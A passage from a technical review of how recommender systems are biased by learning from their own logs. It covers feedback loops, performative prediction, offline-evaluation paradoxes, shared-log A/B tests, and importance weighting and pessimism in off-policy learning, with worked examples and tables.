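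The wording of a survey question also matters. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to their question about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, and 0.58 with answers about whether it matched her interests. The questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. Wanting to return was more closely related to "worth your time" for motivational and how-to videos, and to interest for celebrities and fashion. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several platforms found a similar problem with models that predict survey answers. The same model could work better on some kinds of content than on others, such as cats and politics. A company that replaces clicks with a survey still has to decide which question represents the user's interests.

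Judging single posts also differs from judging a habit. A viewer could truthfully say that she wanted each of thirty videos and still wish she had gone to bed after ten. Surveys about individual videos would miss this because the problem is the length of the session. Surveys over longer periods come closer to measuring it. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people used one of three feeds for two months and answered weekly surveys. One feed ranked extreme and very frequent posters lower, which reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But weekly answers don't distinguish between individual posts.

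Outside researchers can try to connect habits with individual videos by asking users to donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and invited them all to donate their viewing histories. TikTok provides only the last 180 days, with a link to each video and the time when viewing began. Researchers have to infer how long someone watched, as *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) also did with donated TikTok histories. That paper calls the relationship between the share of a video watched and the viewer's interest intuitive. But when researchers infer watch time from the gap before the next video, they can't distinguish someone who watched to the end from someone who put the phone down.

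## What happens when a model learns from data that its predecessor produced?

Even if clicks matched users' own judgements perfectly, a log could still misrepresent what people want, because it records responses only to what the previous model showed. This distortion can occur even when users' tastes stay fixed, which is when it is easiest to see.

### How a head start grows

Suppose two videos are equally good, and viewers click on each 10 per cent of the time they see it. By chance, the first model shows video A to 600 of 1,000 viewers and video B to the other 400. The log then records 60 clicks on A and 40 on B, but not how the 600 viewers who saw A would have responded to B.

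Many training methods treat those missing responses as a lack of interest. One common method, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, learns by comparing two items, one that the user interacted with and one that she didn't. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes the second item as chosen at random from everything the user has not interacted with. A viewer who never saw B can therefore count as evidence against it. In the example, a model that measures interest in clicks per viewer would give A 6 per cent and B 4 per cent, although the true figure is 10 per cent for both.

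If the new model then shows the videos in proportion to their clicks, A keeps its 60 per cent share for ever. But many systems favour their top-scoring items more strongly than that. If the live system uses half the softmax temperature used in training, each round squares the odds of A against B.

| Retrainings | Odds of A against B | Share of A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69.2 |
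| 2 | 5.1 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96.2 |
| 4 | 657 | 99.8 |

After four retrainings, the model almost never recommends B, though no viewer ever preferred A. The latest log contains about 100 clicks on A and none on B, so favoring A seems justified.

A ranking model that estimates clicks per showing would avoid this if engineers used it from the start, because by the fourth round B gets about two showings per thousand viewers, too few to estimate its click rate.

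### A simulated community with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with several kinds of recommender in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean the difficulty of telling which interactions come from a user's preferences and which come from earlier recommendations.

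Their community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. A list of 20 numbers describes each user's tastes, and another describes each item's attributes. The match between the two lists determines the item's utility to that user, which is between 0 and 1 and never changes. Users know an average of 98 per cent of an item's utility in advance, and the platform has none of this information.

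At each step, every user consumes exactly one item that she hasn't had before. She picks the item with the highest value of

$$n^{-0.8} \times P_{ui},$$

where $n$ is the item's place on her list of recommendations and $P_{ui}$ is the part of its utility that she knows. To be chosen over the first item on the list, the tenth must have more than 6.3 times as much known utility. Because users already know nearly everything about the items, recommendations affect them mainly through this order.

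The researchers compared six recommenders. One of their results, shown in the last column of the table, is how much repeated training made randomly paired users consume the same items.

| Recommender | How it ranks items | Extra overlap between random users |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | By how many people have consumed them | Most |
| Matrix factorization | By hidden factors estimated from everyone's past consumption | Intermediate |
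| Social filtering | By what the user's connections have consumed | About the same as matrix factorization |
| Content filtering | By how well their attributes fit the user's estimated tastes | Less, but more than ideal |
| Random | In random order | None |
| Ideal | By their true utility to the user | Baseline for comparison |

Chaney and colleagues simulated each recommender under two training schedules. In the first, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps. The researchers then trained the recommender once and observed it for 50 more steps. In the second, this start-up phase lasted ten steps, and they retrained the recommender on all past data at each of the remaining 90. They repeated every simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

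The paper also states that each simulation ran for 1,000 intervals, but the intervals in each regime add up to 100. With ten new items per interval, 100 intervals produce 1,000 items, so the paper probably reports the number of items as the number of intervals by mistake. A later replication used 100 intervals and 1,000 items.

To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the person most similar to her according to the recommender. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one has consumed. Two people who have each consumed 20 items and share five of them have an index of 5/35, or 0.14. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the index the same pair had under ideal recommendations.

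When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing over the rounds. The random pairs in the table show that this happened across the whole community as well as among similar users.

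The evidence that utility decreases is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the abstract says only that users become more alike without gaining utility. The main evidence is that, for every recommender, users who fell further short of their ideal utility generally had consumption that overlapped more with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users with unusual tastes lose most, because a simplified model represents them badly. But such a model could both lower a user's utility and make her consumption more like her neighbour's, without the second effect causing the first.

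The third result is that matrix factorization left consumption more unequal across items than content filtering did, though both made users alike to a similar degree. The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when people consume all items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for all consumption. A platform that monitored only the similarity of its users would miss the difference between the two methods.

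### How well the simulation replicates

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, without the original code. They ran 400 trials of each recommender in each regime. Repeated training again made users much more alike than training once did, and the random recommender again stayed close to the ideal one. The replication covers only the results on homogeneity, not those on utility or unequal consumption.

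The replication by Lucherini and colleagues is not fully independent of the original paper, which left some details open, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after its first appearance. Lucherini and colleagues tried many interpretations and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. They report that these details were critical for reproducing the results, so the finding may depend on assumptions that neither team set out to test.

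Chaney and colleagues drew new items from a fixed distribution. In an extension, Lucherini and colleagues instead had each creator gradually make more items like the ones people had just consumed. Over 500 steps, individual creators' output narrowed under every recommender, and most under popularity and social filtering. It narrowed even under random recommendations, so feedback from consumption was enough to start the process. Lucherini and colleagues don't treat this as necessarily harmful, since creators may be learning what their audience likes. Either way, the items available to the next model change while users' tastes stay the same.

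### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that change their own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss, or prediction error, on a data point $z$. Each retraining fits the next model to data from the current one:

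$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The data change only when the company deploys a model, not each time it updates the parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues stress this difference in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Growing-batch learning separates updating from deployment in the same way.

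A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. Suppose viewers would watch a video for 2 minutes on average without promotion, and the app promotes videos with high predicted watch times. If the model predicts $\theta$ minutes, viewers watch for $2 + b\theta$ minutes on average, where $b$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Retraining sets the next prediction to this average, so the model is stable when $\theta = 2 + b\theta$.

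| Retrainings | Prediction, $b = 0.5$ | Prediction, $b = 0.9$ | Prediction, $b = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 13.7 | 37.1 |
| Eventually | 4 | 20 | No limit |

With $b = 0.5$, the prediction settles at 4 minutes and is then exactly right, but half of that watch time exists only because the app promotes the video based on the prediction. With $b = 0.9$, the prediction settles more slowly and at a much higher value. With $b = 1.1$, it keeps growing until it reaches the length of the video.

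The general condition also says that the data must not react too strongly to the model. It applies to a loss that is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the model. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

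$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. The example has ordinary random variation around the average, so $b$ must be below 1.

Similarly, whether an initial chance difference between the two equally good videos grows or fades depends on how strongly the system acts on its predictions. Squaring the odds doubles their logarithm, which corresponds to a response strength of 2, so the difference grows. Showing the videos in proportion to their clicks has a strength of 1, so the difference persists. If the live system instead used twice the training temperature, the strength would be 0.5 and the difference would fade, with A's share falling from 60 per cent to 55 and then 53.

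### Why a stable model need not be the best one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it currently produces. Another model might do better on the different data that it would produce itself. To compare models in this way, the theory uses the performative risk,

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

in which the data change along with the model. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

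In the watch-time example with $b = 0.5$, suppose promotion also brings in a more mixed audience, so the variance of watch time is $0.5\theta$. The stable prediction of 4 has no average error, but the variance gives it an expected squared error of 2. A prediction of 3 leads to an actual average of 3.5, so it is off by half a minute, but its expected squared error is $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$, the lowest possible. Ordinary retraining would raise this prediction towards 4, because the observed average would be 3.5.

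The gap is often small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion under different conditions, including some on the curvature of the performative risk.

Without such conditions, the gap can be as large as possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass a demanding calibration test on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk of all. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. If an app's promotion made every forecast come true, a predicted 30 per cent chance of finishing a video would lead 30 per cent of viewers to finish it. Every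 forecast $p$ would then be calibrated and stable, but its expected squared error would be $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10 per cent and 0.25, the maximum, for 50 per cent. The convergence condition fails here because the response strength is exactly 1.

Even a performatively optimal model may be bad for users, because the loss measures prediction error. The ten-item recommender that got stuck on item 5 is an extreme case. It shows only item 5 and predicts that users will click item 5, so its error at predicting the clicked item is zero, the lowest possible loss. Showing item 10 would earn twice the reward.

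The theory also does not explain why the data changed. Dean and colleagues classify performative prediction as a population-level approach, which describes changes in the distribution of users but does not model each person's internal state. A shift in $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ could mean that people's tastes changed or only that they saw different things.

### Testing a new model on the old model's log

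Before deploying a new model, engineers normally test it offline. They hide part of the log during training, often a random 20 per cent, and check how well the model predicts the hidden responses. This test can expose a model that has merely memorized its training data, but not the logging policy's influence, because the same policy chose the items that users were responding to in the hidden part.

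Suppose the old system showed a viewer only football, and she clicked some of it. A new model that correctly ranks cooking first for her gets no credit for this, because the part of the log held back for testing has no cooking clicks, while a model that copies the old system scores well. Chaney and colleagues warn that this bias probably affects well-known research datasets. For example, the film ratings in MovieLens come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in many people's past choices. Collaborative filtering algorithms are therefore likely to do well in tests on these ratings.

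The bias matters particularly for reinforcement learning, which aims to find a policy better than the one in the log. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) examined papers from nine major conferences between January 2017 and October 2022. It found 24 that used reinforcement learning to recommend sequences of items and included an offline evaluation. Of these, 22 tested whether the model ranked the user's next logged item near the top. This test gives higher scores to policies that resemble the logging policy and does not measure how their recommendations would affect later steps.

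The same test can miss serious failures. A model might greatly overestimate the value of an item that the log barely covers and rank it first, with the logged item second. Its offline score would still be good. Engineers would learn of the mistake only after deployment, when the system showed users the overestimated item.

### A few popular items can reverse a comparison

Jadidinejad and colleagues measured how much the items shown most often distort offline tests. They describe the problem as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They cite a medical example in which treatment A for kidney stones succeeded more often than treatment B on both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). Treatment A's overall success rate was still lower, at 78 per cent against 83, because doctors had used it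 mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

In a recommender's log, the earlier system, like the doctors, determines which items get most of the responses. The datasets do not record what it showed, so the researchers estimated each item's exposure from its number of ratings. They then scored pairs of models on all the hidden ratings, and separately on the less exposed and most exposed items. Their measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the items a user liked nearer the top. Each cell in the table gives the two models' scores in the order listed in the first column.

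| Dataset and models | All hidden ratings | Less exposed items | Most exposed items | Share of ratings on the most exposed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: BPR, WMF | 0.373, 0.369 | 0.339, 0.350 | 0.695, 0.418 | 1% (4 items) |
| Netflix: MMMF, MF | 0.269, 0.263 | 0.236, 0.242 | 0.271, 0.229 | 10% (18 items) |
| Yahoo! music: BPR, MF | 0.270, 0.266 | 0.218, 0.250 | 0.622, 0.330 | 8% (5 items) |
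| Coat shopping: GMF, SVD | 0.245, 0.244 | 0.199, 0.215 | 0.612, 0.434 | 7% (5 items) |

BPR (Bayesian Personalised Ranking) and the other abbreviations refer to standard recommendation algorithms. In every row, the second model does better on at least 90 per cent of the ratings, but the first has the higher overall score. On MovieLens, four films out of more than 3,400 are enough to change the winner. The overall difference is statistically significant in every dataset except Coat.

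In the kidney stone case, one treatment was better in both groups, whereas here each model wins in one group. The small group also has a surprisingly large influence on the overall score. Jadidinejad and colleagues say that any reasonable evaluation should favor the model that wins on the large majority of ratings. That isn't obvious from the table alone, since ratings of popular items are real opinions too.

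The Yahoo! and Coat datasets provide better evidence because they also include some users' ratings of items chosen at random, without influence from the earlier system. On these items, the model that had done better on the less exposed items also did better overall, scoring 0.172 against 0.169 on Yahoo! and 0.264 against 0.248 on Coat.

The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so they also ranked 104 models with both the ordinary offline test and the test on random items. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.62 on Yahoo! and only 0.20 on Coat. Coat has just 290 crowdsourced participants, so the Yahoo! figure is probably a better guide to real platforms. That figure suggests that offline tests are informative but often put two models in the wrong order.

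Leaving out the most exposed items raised agreement to 0.72 on Yahoo! and 0.51 on Coat. But these figures cover a model's entire ranking, and users see only the top of it. When the researchers scored only the top five items, the same exclusion lowered agreement on Yahoo! from 0.60 to 0.41, so removing the most exposed items is not a reliable remedy.

### When both arms of a live test share a log

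A live A/B test should avoid these problems, but the models usually keep training during the test, often on data pooled from both groups. Each model then learns from responses to the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023).

Let $Y(1,d)$ be the average outcome under the new algorithm when the available training data are $d$, and $Y(0,d)$ the outcome under the old one. The company wants to know what would happen if it switched everyone, which is

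$$Y(1, d_{\text{new}}) - Y(0, d_{\text{old}}),$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{old}}$ are the data that would exist if all users had the new or the old algorithm. A test with a shared log measures

$$Y(1, d_{\text{mixed}}) - Y(0, d_{\text{mixed}}).$$

The two expressions have no terms in common. The two errors don't necessarily cancel, because the algorithms may benefit unequally from each other's data.

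Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a live test on a recommender with millions of users. The new algorithm boosted recently published content, and the company assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other, which limits how much friends in different groups can influence each other. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those that had watched much the same content as the boosted countries before the test engaged more with the boosted content during it. This is probably because the old algorithm learned about new items from viewers in the boosted countries. But countries with similar viewing habits might have shared some trends anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared training data.

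Brennan and colleagues examined three ways to reduce the bias, each with a drawback. A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on its own group's data. Algorithms perform worse with less data, and the new one's performance drops more if it has only a small share of users. A second design also divides the items between the groups, which leaves each algorithm with fewer to recommend. The third assigns clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. This uses all the data, but it works well only if users in different clusters have little influence on one another's recommendations. In simulations, all three reduced the bias to some extent.

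*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that a shared log can make the worse algorithm look better, as well as bias the measured size of the difference. A bias in the size alone might not matter to companies, which often need to know only which algorithm is better. The paper compares simple bandit algorithms that differ in how much they explore, including a greedy algorithm that always picks the item with the best average so far. In a shared test, the exploring algorithm takes the risk of showing items that may be worse, while both algorithms learn from the results.

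Suppose one video has a click rate of 5 per cent and another has 10. Because of misleading early data, the greedy algorithm always shows the first, so it gets 5 clicks per 100 showings when it learns only from its own data. A rival shows the better video 90 per cent of the time and picks at random otherwise, which gives it 9.75 clicks per 100. If the company tests them with a shared log, the greedy algorithm soon learns from its rival's data that the second video is better. It then gets 10 clicks per 100 and wins the test. If the company then deploys the greedy algorithm to everyone, the exploration stops, and the algorithm can again settle on a worse video when new ones arrive.

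Li, Wang and Wang prove that this can happen in general. They measure performance by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best item. The greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm. The true difference in regret between the two algorithms therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The difference measured while they share data has the wrong sign and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Between a thousand rounds and a million, the true difference grows about a thousandfold while the measured one roughly doubles.

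If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data changes neither the winner of the test nor the order of magnitude of the difference. The danger is specific to algorithms that explore too little, which depend most on data from other algorithms. These theorems cover simple algorithms with fixed click rates, so they don't show how often real tests pick the wrong winner. But they give a reason to expect that an outer loop of A/B tests with shared data will tend to remove exploration from a recommender.

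Companies often give a new algorithm to a small share of users first and then increase the share in stages. Li, Wang and Wang also propose a check that uses these stages. If average performance across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm, because the winner was relying on data that its rival is no longer producing. But the stages happen at different times, so a holiday or a run of weak videos could also lower the average.

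## Can the bias in logged data be corrected?

A log has many rows for the items the old policy showed often and few for the rest. If engineers know how likely that policy was to show each item, they can compensate with importance weighting, which counts the rows for items it was unlikely to show more heavily.

### Reweighting the rows

Let $\beta$ be the logging policy and $\pi$ the new one. The new policy's expected reward in a given state is an average over its own choices, which the log does not contain. Multiplying and dividing by $\beta$ turns it into an average over the old policy's choices:

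$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a)\right]$$

The ratio $\pi/\beta$, called the importance weight, is how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to make the logged choice.

In the earlier football and cooking example, the old policy showed football 80 per cent of the time, and 1,000 recommendations brought 40 football clicks and 20 cooking clicks. If a new policy reversed the proportions, football rows would get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and cooking rows $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The weighted total is $40 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 4 = 90$ clicks, or 9 per 100 recommendations. Deploying the new policy would give the same figure with click rates of 5 per cent for football and 10 per cent for cooking, since $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10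 = 9$.

In training, the weight multiplies each row's effect on the policy, so the old policy's frequencies cancel out. This is why the corrected learner in the ten-item example found the best item even though the worst item appeared most often in the log.

The method needs the logging probabilities. Ideally the app would record them when it makes each recommendation, but YouTube could not do this because many recommenders contributed to its log and some always showed their top choice. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities by giving their model a second output that predicts what the mixture of old recommenders would have shown a user in a given state. They trained this output on every logged recommendation, including those that earned no reward, since leaving those out would have biased the estimate.

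Researchers in causal inference call the logging probability the propensity, the chance that a person with a given history receives a given treatment. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this correspondence alone does not justify reading the result causally. Among other conditions, the recorded history must account for whatever influenced both the choice and the response.

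Weighting logged rows by the inverse of their logging probability can fail when the log omits something the recommender used. Suppose another team's recommender promotes football on match nights, but the log does not record the fixtures. On match nights, which are half of all nights, the feed shows football 90 per cent of the time and viewers click on it 20 per cent of the time. On other nights, those figures are 10 per cent and 4 per cent. The logging probability therefore appears to be 50 per cent, so a policy that always shows football gets a weight of 2 for each football row. Its estimated click rate is 18.4 per cent, but its true rate would be 12 per cent. The estimate is too high because the football rows come mostly from nights when people wanted football, and the weights don't correct for that.

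### Why engineers cap the weights

Even with exact logging probabilities, importance weighting is correct only on average. Suppose the old policy showed a video once in 1,000 recommendations and the new policy would always show it. Each logged showing then gets a weight of 1,000. If the video's true click rate is 10 per cent, a log of 10,000 recommendations will contain about ten showings and one click, but the number of clicks will vary by chance.

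| Clicks in the log | Chance of this (%) | Estimated click rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 0 |
| 1 | 37 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 or more | 8 | 30 or more |

The estimate is wrong by at least ten percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time. During training, a policy can overfit to a few logged choices that earned a high reward by chance.

The usual remedy is to cap the weight at some number $c$:

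$$\bar{\omega}_c(s,a) = \min\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},\; c\right)$$

With a cap of 20, each click in the example adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate instead of 10. The estimate then varies much less by chance, but it averages 0.2 per cent when the true value is 10 per cent. Capping biases the estimate against rarely shown items, the items the correction was supposed to help.

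YouTube did better with a fairly tight cap on the weights. Chen and colleagues used a cap of $e^3$, about 20, in the live system. When they raised it to $e^5$, about 148, the time users spent watching videos fell by 0.52 per cent. They also tried rescaling the weights to a fixed total and penalizing policies that moved far from the logging policy, but neither improved the results further.

Weights become even less stable when the reward depends on a whole session. The full weight for the choice at step $t$ is then

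$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s_t)$ is how often users reach state $s_t$ under policy $\pi$. The first factor adjusts for which states users reach, the second for the present choice and the last for the choices that follow. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of twenty choices, their combined weight is more than a million.

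Chen and colleagues keep only the middle factor. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers in the log are absorbed in cooking videos, but the new policy would raise that share to 20 per cent. Training still weights those viewers as 1 per cent of the audience, so the policy may serve them poorly once there are many of them. The resulting loss is provably limited by how much the two policies differ. The guarantee is therefore strongest for small changes, but a recommender on a site like YouTube may have to change a lot between versions.

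### A page instead of a single video

Standard correction looks for the single best item, but YouTube fills a page. Chen and colleagues treat the page as the result of drawing $K$ times from the policy and removing duplicates. If the policy gives a video probability $p$, the video appears somewhere on the page with probability

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Training should now increase the reward from videos that appear on the page, so what matters is how much a small rise in $p$ raises $\alpha$. That is the derivative,

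$$\frac{d\alpha}{dp} = K(1-p)^{K-1},$$

and top-$K$ correction multiplies each row's ordinary importance weight by it. With $K = 16$, the value that YouTube used first, the multiplier behaves as follows.

| Probability per draw (%) | Chance of being on the page (%) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 81.5 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 99.7 | 0.08 |

If the policy rarely draws a good video, training raises that video's probability almost sixteen times as strongly as usual. If the policy draws a good video 30 per cent of the time, the video is practically certain to be on the page already, so training almost stops raising its probability and other videos can gain some.

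In a simulation with ten items and room to show two, the best item had a reward of 10, the second best 9 and the rest 1 each. Standard correction gave nearly all the probability to the best item, which left the second best hard to distinguish from the poor ones. Top-$K$ correction also gave the second best a substantial share. The optimum, calculated by hand, is 53 per cent for the best item, 47 per cent for the second best and nothing for the others.

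### YouTube's live experiments

Chen and colleagues tested each of these ideas on YouTube users. Their results, published in 2019, describe the system at that time. They compared each new version with whatever was then in production and trained the next version on the production system's log, so the gains can't simply be added together.

The first step was to add exploration. The system kept a few of its top recommendations and filled the remaining places by sampling from a shortlist of other likely videos. It did not pick at random from the whole catalogue, because some videos would have been inappropriate. In a first test, which changed what users saw but not how the model was trained, view time did not change significantly.

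A second test measured whether data from sampled recommendations improves a model trained on it. The researchers put 90 per cent of users in one group and 5 per cent in each of two others. The large group and one small group got the model's top choices, and the other small group got sampled recommendations. The researchers trained one model on data from the large group and the first small group, and another on data from the large group and the second, so both had the same amount of data. View time was 0.07 per cent higher with the second model. The gain is tiny but statistically significant, and only about one in nineteen of the users in the second model's training data had seen sampled recommendations.

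The next test used ordinary off-policy correction, with the single weight $\pi/\beta$. The proportion of nominations from outside the old model's top-ranked videos nearly tripled, so correction reduced the advantage of videos the old system already favoured. View time did not change significantly, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53 per cent.

Top-$K$ correction had the largest effect on view time, raising it by 0.85 per cent over the standard correction, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent. Later tests of $K$ confirmed that planning for a page was worthwhile. Compared with $K = 16$, view time was 0.66 per cent lower with $K = 1$, 0.35 per cent lower with $K = 2$, and about the same with $K = 32$. In a follow-up test, $K = 8$ raised view time by 0.15 per cent.

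Ordinary correction increased the number of videos users viewed but not the minutes they watched, while top-$K$ correction slightly reduced the number of videos. Chen and colleagues concluded from the first increase that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". By that measure, top-$K$ correction would have made people enjoy YouTube slightly less. If minutes watched measured enjoyment instead, ordinary correction would not have increased it.

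After ordinary correction, people spread about the same time over more videos, so the average view was roughly 0.5 per cent shorter. After top-$K$ correction, the average view was about 1 per cent longer. Shorter views could mean that people were sampling more widely or that they were giving up on more videos. Longer views could mean that the videos were better or just that they were longer. Neither change shows whether people enjoyed the videos more, because none of these experiments measured the user's own reward.

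### Crediting a choice for what follows

One-factor correction also misjudges choices that lead to rewards later. Suppose a music feed opens with a quiet track that gets no likes itself, but a certain second track always gets a like if it comes next. The old policy played that second track after the first 10 per cent of the time, and the new policy would do so 90 per cent of the time. With only the first factor, training credits the opening track with 0.1 likes, the average that followed it in the log. Including the next factor, 0.9/0.1, raises the credit to 0.9, which is correct for the new policy.

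In the VK music study, Matveev and colleagues limited the number of these factors and capped their product. They compared several settings on a public log of five billion interactions by estimating each policy's average discounted reward per session.

| Factors in the weight | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.6130 |
| 1 | 0.6250 |
| 5 | 0.6292 |
| 10 | 0.6306 |
| 15 | 0.6295 |

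A single factor provides about two thirds of the total gain. Beyond ten factors, the estimate falls slightly, possibly because of the extra variance. For comparison, a model trained to predict tracks that listeners liked or finished scored 0.6184.

These offline estimates are hard to check. They come from a doubly robust estimator, which simulates listeners' responses with a learned model and then uses reweighted logged rewards to correct the simulator's errors. The estimator is close to unbiased if either the simulator or the logging probabilities are accurate, but both may be inaccurate. On the same data, reweighting alone estimated that a model trained to imitate the log would earn a reward of 1.31 per session, although sessions in the log earned 0.59. Matveev and colleagues suggest that the capping and the imperfect estimate of the logging policy explain the discrepancy. Because one part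 of the method can be this inaccurate, a difference of 1 per cent between one factor and ten needs to be confirmed in a live test.

Their preferred cap is also low, at 0.5. A row gets a weight of 1 when both policies are equally likely to make the choice, so this cap reduces the weight of even ordinary rows. The correction can still reduce the weight of choices that the new policy would avoid, but it gives no extra weight to good choices that the old policy seldom made. Higher caps made the model worse at retrieving the tracks in the log and did not improve the doubly robust estimate.

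The paper seems to overstate how well whole-session training avoids the bias that comes from ignoring which states users reach. The method drops the ratios for all earlier choices in the session. When the state is the user's full history, the product of those ratios is exactly the factor $d^{\pi}/d^{\beta}$, because listeners' response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

### Pessimism about what the log barely covers

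Reweighting can't help with items the old policy never showed, because the log has no rows for them. Items with only a few rows can be overrated by systems that rank by predicted reward. Suppose 1,000 videos all have a true click rate of 5 per cent, and the log has 20 showings of each. By chance, about three of them will have five or more clicks, an observed rate of at least 25 per cent. A system that ranks by observed rates will put those videos at the top, even though they are no better than the others.

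Pessimistic methods guard against this by lowering each predicted reward according to its uncertainty:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the prediction, $u$ measures its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the learner is. Other pessimistic methods keep the new policy close to the logging policy, which has much the same effect.

A popular video might have 800 clicks in 10,000 showings, and a new one two clicks in 20. In the table, uncertainty is two standard errors, a common rough margin for sampling error.

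| Rule | Popular video (%) | New video (%) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated click rate | 8.0 | 10.0 | New |
| Estimate minus uncertainty | 7.5 | −3.4 | Popular |
| Estimate plus uncertainty | 8.5 | 23.4 | New |

A click rate can't be negative, and the −3.4 only reflects how little data there is. The cautious choice is sensible for a learner that has one log and will never get another. In a growing batch, however, the new video isn't shown again, so its estimate stays just as uncertain and it loses the next round too. The last rule in the table is optimistic and favours uncertain items, which makes it a form of exploration.

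Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, measured how far pessimism favours what is already popular. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer. The researchers built simulated users from a dataset in which 1,411 people had each watched all 3,327 videos, so the simulator could look up a real response to any recommendation. Each simulated session lasted at most 30 videos. The popular categories in the table are the 12 out of 31 that covered 80 per cent of the items in the training data.

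| Learner | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Recommendations from popular categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36 |
| Importance weighting | 0.77 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 22 |
| Pessimism | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48 |
| Pessimism plus diversity term | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38 |

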